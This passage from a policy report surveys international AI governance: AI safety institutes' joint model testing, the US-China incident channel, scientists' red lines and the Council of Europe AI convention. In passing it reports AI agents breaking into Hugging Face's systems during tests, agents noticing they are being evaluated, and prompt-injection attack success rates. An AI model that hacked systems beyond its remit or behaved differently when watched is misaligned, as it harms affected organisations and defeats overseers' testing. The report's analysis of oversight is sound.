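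The code shows that a voluntary practice can acquire legal force, but the promises did not produce the law. Negotiators had nearly finished the AI Act by the end of 2023, months before the Seoul summit. Companies supplied the format of the safety framework, and a legislature that was already acting gave it legal force. California is a better example for defenders of the promises, because its law on frontier models came in 2025, after most of the frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

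Legal force has not yet made the frameworks stronger. Zhu compared three revisions made before the California law took effect in January 2026 with five made afterwards. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes before the law and 67 percent after it, and most changes to existing commitments still weakened them. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. But both the EU code and the California law let a company explain a revision in general terms, so Zhu proposed requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

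A law that fines companies for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework separate from its older voluntary policy, and the framework's wording on updates closely follows the California law. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. Regulators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting the minimum content themselves. The EU code partly does this, although each company still defines its own risk levels.

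Parts of the Paris Call could become law fairly easily, particularly those on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, because an inspector could check whether these exist. France, Finland and the Netherlands already apply the AI Act and could press for such duties through the EU. Britain has put off its own AI law while it seeks an international agreement. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has not signed the Call.

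## Government institutes that test models together

Developers run most of the tests that their safety frameworks depend on, and they interpret the results. An AI safety institute gives a government its own testers. Its staff write tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping a novice make a pathogen, and try to get around a model's protections. They also study how to test well, which is still a new field. Most institutes can tell a company what they found but are not regulators, so the company decides whether to release the model.

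Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Unlike companies, government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and leads a national security taskforce on AI testing. According to NIST, the taskforce included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

### How testers get access before release

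A company usually signs an agreement with the institute and then gives the institute's testers remote access to a nearly finished model. Sometimes the company switches off some of the protections so that the testers can see what the underlying model can do. The testers report back privately, often after only days or weeks of work.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST withheld the text of the agreements because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed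 agreements in May 2026.

A presidential order of June 2026 created a second route, which lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues noted that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives NIST only a consulting role, and does not mention testing. It was unclear whether the institute's testers would benefit. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

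### The network and its members

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November that year, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose membership has not changed since.

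China did not join the agreements reached in Seoul. It also had no single national institute when the network started, although several Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart in February 2025. A more lasting obstacle to Chinese membership is probably that governments that test models for hacking and weapons skills would have to show a rival what they look for and what they find. Members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, but only after release.

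### The joint exercises

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up answers to questions about a supplied text. One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Such material is too easy to reveal much about danger, but NIST said the aim was to explore how institutes could align their methods.

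The next two exercises were much larger.

| | Second exercise, early 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Third exercise, July 2025: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed | Two unnamed open models |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not varied |
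| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass protections | 156 tasks per language for AI agents with simulated tools | 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
| Who scored | An AI judge and human annotators | Two AI judges and human annotators | A program that checked whether the agent had found a hidden string |

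*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that people judged, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them.

The institutes used a common scoring guide, but their annotators still judged answers differently. French and English annotators read two answers with similar content, and only the French annotator thought the details would help someone break the law. Canada's annotator judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, which made some prompts pointless. For example, a request to copy T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* cannot test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016.

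In the third exercise, the agents passed far fewer tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates on fraud and data leaks of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or being unable to work the tools, and in English about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in such a failure. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may differ in real use.

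In the hacking tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see which affected the scores. The choice of puzzles made the biggest difference. One model succeeded in 67.5 percent of its attempts on one set of puzzles and 10.5 percent on the other, so a government that read only one of these scores could badly misjudge the model's skill. Faulty tests also lowered the scores, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's.

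In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly tested agents for data leakage in routine use, following up an earlier finding that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. None of the three network exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control. The institutes have mostly practised testing for everyday harms, which are easier to discuss openly.

### How one set of answers gets two scores

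The Japanese results from the second exercise show how much scoring can matter. One model answered 400 prompts in Japanese, and both the AI judge and human annotators marked every answer.

- The AI judge found 41 answers unacceptable. That leaves 359 acceptable answers, or 89.75 percent.
- The human annotators found 81 unacceptable. That leaves 319 acceptable answers, or 79.75 percent.

If two countries both required 85 percent, the model would pass in the one that used the AI judge and fail in the one that used people, although its answers were identical. The Japanese institute thought the AI judge showed promise for screening, because people also rejected every answer it rejected. But it missed 40 of the 81 answers that people rejected, which is a serious weakness in a screen for harmful content. The annotators could also see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

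Translation can shift results even more. Attacks that hid instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Part of that gap may come from the translation and part from weaker protections in Japanese, but testers cannot separate the two effects using only the overall success rates. There is weaker evidence that changing the prompt affects results. In the third exercise, one model's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles fell from 56.5 to 50.8 percent when the testers changed its instructions, but a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from such changes.

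These differences matter for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the test. A regulator in Tokyo that receives a score of 90 percent from abroad needs to know who marked the answers, in which language, and with what instructions. Otherwise it may accept a model that its own testers would have failed.

### New names and a narrower purpose

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary asked it to keep testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

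The network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade press immediately noticed that the new name left out "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

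The language changed more than the institutes' work did. The American institute signed three more testing agreements after it was renamed, and the British one still studies loss of control. Dropping "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, since its vice president had dismissed the subject at the Paris summit. But the network now describes its purpose largely as helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence, which gives it less reason to look for results that would delay a release.

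### Guidance in 2026 and the Paris declaration

In February 2026 the network published points of agreement and open questions about automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July its members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers always use the same criteria and graders to score models they are comparing, and that they check an AI judge's grades against human grades on a sample of answers. Testers may vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities, but they should record every change and its effect.

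The network's guide does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's protections, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task such as making a weapon. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes that follow it should get comparable numbers but could still disagree about whether those numbers are alarming. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute has argued that testers should publish their methods but withhold details that would help attackers or let developers train for the test.

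The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026, also known as the Paris Call, gives the network a public role. In the text published by Government.nl, the signatories recognised that NAAIMES can help make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The text provides no money for this and sets no deadline. Only four of the network's ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, are listed as signatories, so the other six have not promised to contribute anything.

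### What aviation has that AI testing lacks

Aviation shows what mutual recognition requires. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept the airworthiness certificate that another state has issued for an aircraft on its register, if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO also audits the work of national authorities. An airline can therefore fly to dozens of countries without a new inspection in each.

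Most AI institutes test models by invitation, unlike aviation authorities, which can demand to see a design before they certify it. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Others may follow, since the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

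AI tests also have no common pass mark. Nobody knows which score on a hacking test corresponds to a tolerable risk, whereas engineers have learned from decades of tests and accidents how strong a wing must be. Formal standards bodies have not set a limit, and each company chooses its own. Governments could start by agreeing on results that would trigger a closer look, which requires less certainty than declaring a model safe.

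An aviation authority can ground an aircraft that another country has certified. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the American regulator that had certified it did. Mutual recognition of aircraft certificates survived because states could still act when they stopped trusting one. The AI Act gives the EU a similar power to restrict a model. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article, the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026. But no government has agreed to act on a bad result from another country's institute. The institutes already test models together, but mutual recognition of AI tests is still only a proposal.

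### Ten members and everyone else

The network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 in the EU. Kenya is the only African country in the network, and no Latin American country has joined. India hosted the 2026 summit but is not a member.

Defenders of a small group can point to its speed. Within eight months of the launch, the members had completed three exercises and translated thousands of prompts and tools. Engineers could agree on how to mark a borderline answer without negotiating a declaration. A few institutes that trust each other can also share findings that would be dangerous to publish. A forum of 193 governments would struggle to do either.

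The objection is partly about fairness and partly practical. People everywhere use these models, but most of their governments have no say in the testing. The institutes also chose languages that their own staff could speak, so neither of the larger exercises included Spanish or Arabic. If protections are weak in an untested language, an attacker anywhere can translate a request into it, so the members' own safety depends partly on expertise they have excluded.

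The network could fix this without admitting every government to its most sensitive work. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, and other countries could contribute tasks and annotators in the same way. Participants in the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised also wanted independent evaluators outside the institutes. The shared repository promised in Paris would help them get started, but they would still need computing power, trained staff and, for closed models, a developer willing to give them access.

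## Talks and warning channels between the United States and China

China is not a member of the network of testing institutes, so the United States and China have had to discuss dangerous models with each other directly. Other countries have a large stake in these talks because the two countries host about nine-tenths of the AI computing capacity that the UN's scientific panel counted. Even a strict treaty on frontier AI that every other government signed and obeyed would cover only the remaining tenth.

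A treaty that only one of the United States and China joined would cover more than a treaty that neither joined, but it would be fragile, because the government that joined would restrain its own companies while its main rival's companies carried on. Other countries have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. That leverage could make an agreement harder to cheat on, but it could hardly replace American or Chinese consent.

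### How the Cold War channels worked

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Some people have likened it to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Unlike the older channels, the AI channel does not yet have detailed instructions.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried only written messages. Operators at the Pentagon typed the president's message in English, encrypted it and sent it by teleprinter to Moscow, where Soviet staff translated it. Messages from Moscow came in Russian. Each government had to keep the link running and deliver any message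 promptly to its leader, but did not have to reply. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

The hotline left leaders to decide when to use it. A 1971 agreement limited that choice by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.

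The US-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 dealt with harassment between warships and aircraft. It required captains to keep their distance, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close to the other side's ships, and not to simulate attacks on them. After a collision or near miss, the two navies exchanged information through naval attachés in each other's capitals. Their delegations also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Much of this work was routine and out of the public eye, which made it easier for officers to admit mistakes.

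In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and mostly send standard notices. For example, before a test launch of an intercontinental missile, one centre gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. The receiving centre passes this on so that officers who detect the launch know it is a test.

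The United States and China have crisis lines, including a presidential hotline agreed in 1998 and a defence line agreed in 2008, but these have often failed to reach anyone. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Chinese strategists have long suspected that such lines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. Beijing may come to suspect that an AI channel would likewise make the United States more comfortable taking risks.

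### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments described the exchange as constructive, but their accounts otherwise had little in common. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. No second round took place before Biden left office.

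Biden and Xi themselves made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments published this, which makes it the firmest joint position the two countries have taken on AI.

The nuclear statement is narrow, because a president who has ten minutes to respond to an attack and relies on an AI system's assessment that the attack is real still formally controls the decision. The two countries have agreed to the statement on paper, but neither offered to let the other examine its command systems, and it is hard to see how either could without exposing secrets.

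### Three meetings in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two sides agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford, saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

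The details came in September, around Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI the weekend before the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel. On 24 September Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

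Within two days, both governments had published lists of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the passages on AI, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and reported that both sides had agreed to use the term. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement about names.

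An official who took "SI incidents" in the researchers' narrower sense, as incidents involving AI far beyond human ability, could later conclude that the channel does not apply to a rogue agent built on an ordinary commercial model.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and lasted about an hour. Bessent is the only source for the most important result reported from it. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and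 that Trump listed "super intelligence" after farm products and energy as an area for cooperation.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
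| Shared term for AI (September) | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Humans in major military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Trump, but not defined | Not mentioned |
| Coordination on AI's security risks (Shenzhen) | Not part of Bessent's account | Xi called for it |

The military agreement would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its wording is looser. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. Xi may have agreed to something despite Beijing's silence, since published accounts of such meetings leave a good deal out. But the agreement does not yet qualify as agreed on paper, because there is no text that either side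 could hold the other to.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if Trump will accept a private understanding with Beijing but no rules written by a larger group. China also wants a larger group to write rules, and promotes this through the UN and its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

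A fourth meeting is expected in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The leaders are also due to decide there on the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January, so they will have less time to discuss AI.

### What the incident channel still lacks

On 10 November Bessent confirmed the plan for a direct line for each government to warn the other if something went badly wrong. The two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. The two governments have agreed to the channel, but neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention that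 it has opened, or that the Dialogue held its November session.

If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's tests got into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from an American data centre and might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick message from Washington could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but three things it would depend on have not yet been settled.

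Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would give. The Shanghai case looks like an obvious one, but it is less clear whether a government should report agents that escaped from a test without doing damage, or a foreign gang that uses a Chinese open model to attack American banks. A narrow definition would exclude the early warnings, while a broad one would require each government to tell its main rival about its companies' failures every few weeks.

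The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, while the government's model testers work in the Commerce Department. The company that runs a model would learn of an incident before either department. California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An alert that took 15 days to reach Beijing would be useless in the Shanghai case. The warning channel therefore needs a fast domestic reporting rule in each country and staff on duty around the clock at both ends.

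The published texts impose no duty to reply to an alert, to explain or to shut anything down. The 1971 agreement is a usable model because it required the owner of the weapon to warn the other side and deal with the danger. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to stop the agents and give the victim whatever it needs to block them.

These alerts would also be much harder to verify than the notices sent through the nuclear channels. A Soviet officer who received notice of a missile test could watch on radar whether the missile went where the Americans had said it would. A Chinese official told that an attack was an accident has no such check, and a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. The alert would be more believable if it included something the receiver could test, such as the addresses of the machines the agents were using. Sending those would reveal a little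 about the sender's systems, so it would help if the two sides agreed in advance on the minimum to share.

The September list also includes a promise that may help: the two militaries are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That would be valuable, because Trump said in Shenzhen that the relationship would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

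### The scientists' red lines

Researchers from the two countries had already agreed on much more specific limits than their governments later did. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, senior computer scientists from Canada, the United States and China, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. Further meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants attend as individuals, so they can discuss proposals that diplomats would need permission to raise.

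In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

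Some of these lines are easier to apply than others. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but people will disagree about when an increase in influence becomes undue. The line on self-improvement is also hard to reconcile with current practice, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, with varying amounts of human approval. No organisation is responsible for ruling on breaches, so after the Hugging Face break-in there was none to decide whether the agents had crossed the line on cyberattacks.

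In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed agreements between countries on emergency preparedness, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on verification. The first proposal resembles the incident channel that the governments announced two years later.

Evidence that the scientists influenced the governments is thin. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named AI's help with chemical and biological weapons and its evasion of human oversight as severe risks, but China did not join that text, and neither worry was new. Xi's insistence that AI should remain under human control cannot have come from the scientists, because the Chinese government had used the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative days before they published their first statement. The better argument for influence is who was involved. Bengio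 went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chair the UN's panel, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has taken part in the dialogues.

Other unofficial talks may also deserve some credit for the Lima statement. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on military AI since 2019, well before the statement. The work continued at Brookings in October 2026, when experts there discussed what the new government dialogue could usefully do, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

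### Cover for competition?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Sceptics can fairly question Washington's commitment to cooperation, and they argue that each government talks about safety to look responsible while trying to win the AI race. Bessent gave this view some support when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

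Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious too. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September visit that they said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected tighter controls to follow, which they did. Former American officials who support the talks told Chow that the meetings would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over hawks in Congress, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send delegates who know little about China's AI work.

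The opposing view is that warning channels are needed mainly between countries that distrust each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. A Cold War precedent supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the incidents-at-sea agreement in May 1972, the same month that American aircraft mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Neither side stopped building missiles or spying on the other's fleet. The agreement lasted because both navies wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors by accident, however bad relations became.

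The chip controls are therefore weak evidence that the incident channel cannot work, because it requires neither side to give up an advantage. They are a much bigger obstacle to an agreement that would limit how either country develops AI. China would have little reason to accept a limit that preserved an American lead, and the United States has said it intends to keep one. Even the planned exchange on testing methods may suffer, since a rival could learn from a detailed test for hacking skill what the tester considers possible.

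The two governments could remove much of the doubt about the channel by switching it on. The operators of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so both governments knew the link worked before they needed it. The United States and China could name the offices at each end and start sending test messages without settling their disputes over chips.

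## Binding treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and China have not put any of their understandings about AI into a treaty. Other governments have tried to write binding rules in two main places. In Strasbourg, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, finished a convention on AI in 2024. In Geneva, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

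### From negotiation to national law

The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took two years to negotiate the text of the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI*. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and governments could sign it from 5 September.

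A government signs a treaty to show that it approves of the text and may join. To become a party, it must ratify the treaty, which usually means winning a vote in parliament and then depositing a formal document with the organisation that administers the treaty. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. Even then, a state may have to change its own law before its officials and companies must do anything differently.

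A state consents to be bound by the Council of Europe convention (2024) when it ratifies, not when it signs. The United States and Britain both signed on the first day but have not ratified, so neither has any duties under the convention. The EU ratified 20 months after signing. In between, the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

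The convention does not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the remaining four ratifications had come on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

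France, Germany and Italy do not appear separately in the Dutch database, although the Council of Europe advertises 21 signatories "including all G7 members". The claim presumably counts the EU's signature as theirs. China and India did not help to negotiate the text, so they could join only after it enters into force and if every existing party agreed to invite them.

### What the convention requires

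The parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, and must take measures against the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. They must also apply principles including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and the system wrongly turns someone down. Under the convention, if the system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that the city documents the system's use and that the applicant can learn enough to contest the decision. The applicant must also be able to complain to an authority. Where appropriate, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.

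Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life, include monitoring and documentation and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

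A state can meet many of these duties without passing a new law, because they require it to "adopt or maintain" measures. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts existing legislation, administrative guidance and even measures that are not legally binding. It also states that the convention is not intended to create new human rights. The report is a guide to understanding the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it.

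The convention gives states the most freedom in how they treat private companies. Early drafts covered public bodies and companies alike, but negotiators dropped this in July 2023. The final text applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway and the EU chose the principles and duties, which the EU will apply through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Private firms build nearly all frontier models, so the choice each state makes largely determines how much the convention can do about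 those models.

The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The convention does cover ordinary police work and civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and propose amendments. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

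### Which frontier risks it reaches

| Risk | Does the convention reach it? |
|---|---|
| A system in use discriminates or wrongly denies people a service | Yes, this is its main subject |
| Someone uses AI to manipulate an election | Yes, through a general duty to protect democratic processes |
| A released model helps someone make a biological weapon | Only if a state treats this as a risk to human rights, and no article mentions it |
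| A model escapes control before release | Mostly not, because the convention exempts most research and development |
| An army uses AI to choose targets | No |
| A company trains a much more capable model | No, there is no limit on capability or training compute |

The exemption for research does not extend to testing that has the potential to interfere with human rights, which could matter for frontier models. The convention would arguably cover a test in which AI agents broke into another company's systems and reached its users' personal data. The parties must also, "as appropriate", exchange information about significant risks that have arisen in research, even when that research is otherwise exempt.

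The Council of Europe comes closest to addressing loss of control in the convention's explanatory report. The report says that when AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect people's rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override. The requirement is sensible but hard to meet for the most capable models. However, it is guidance on a single article about fair procedure and would not require any developer to withhold a model.

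### A decade of talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1981, which has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. A group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017.

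The experts have agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the others (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

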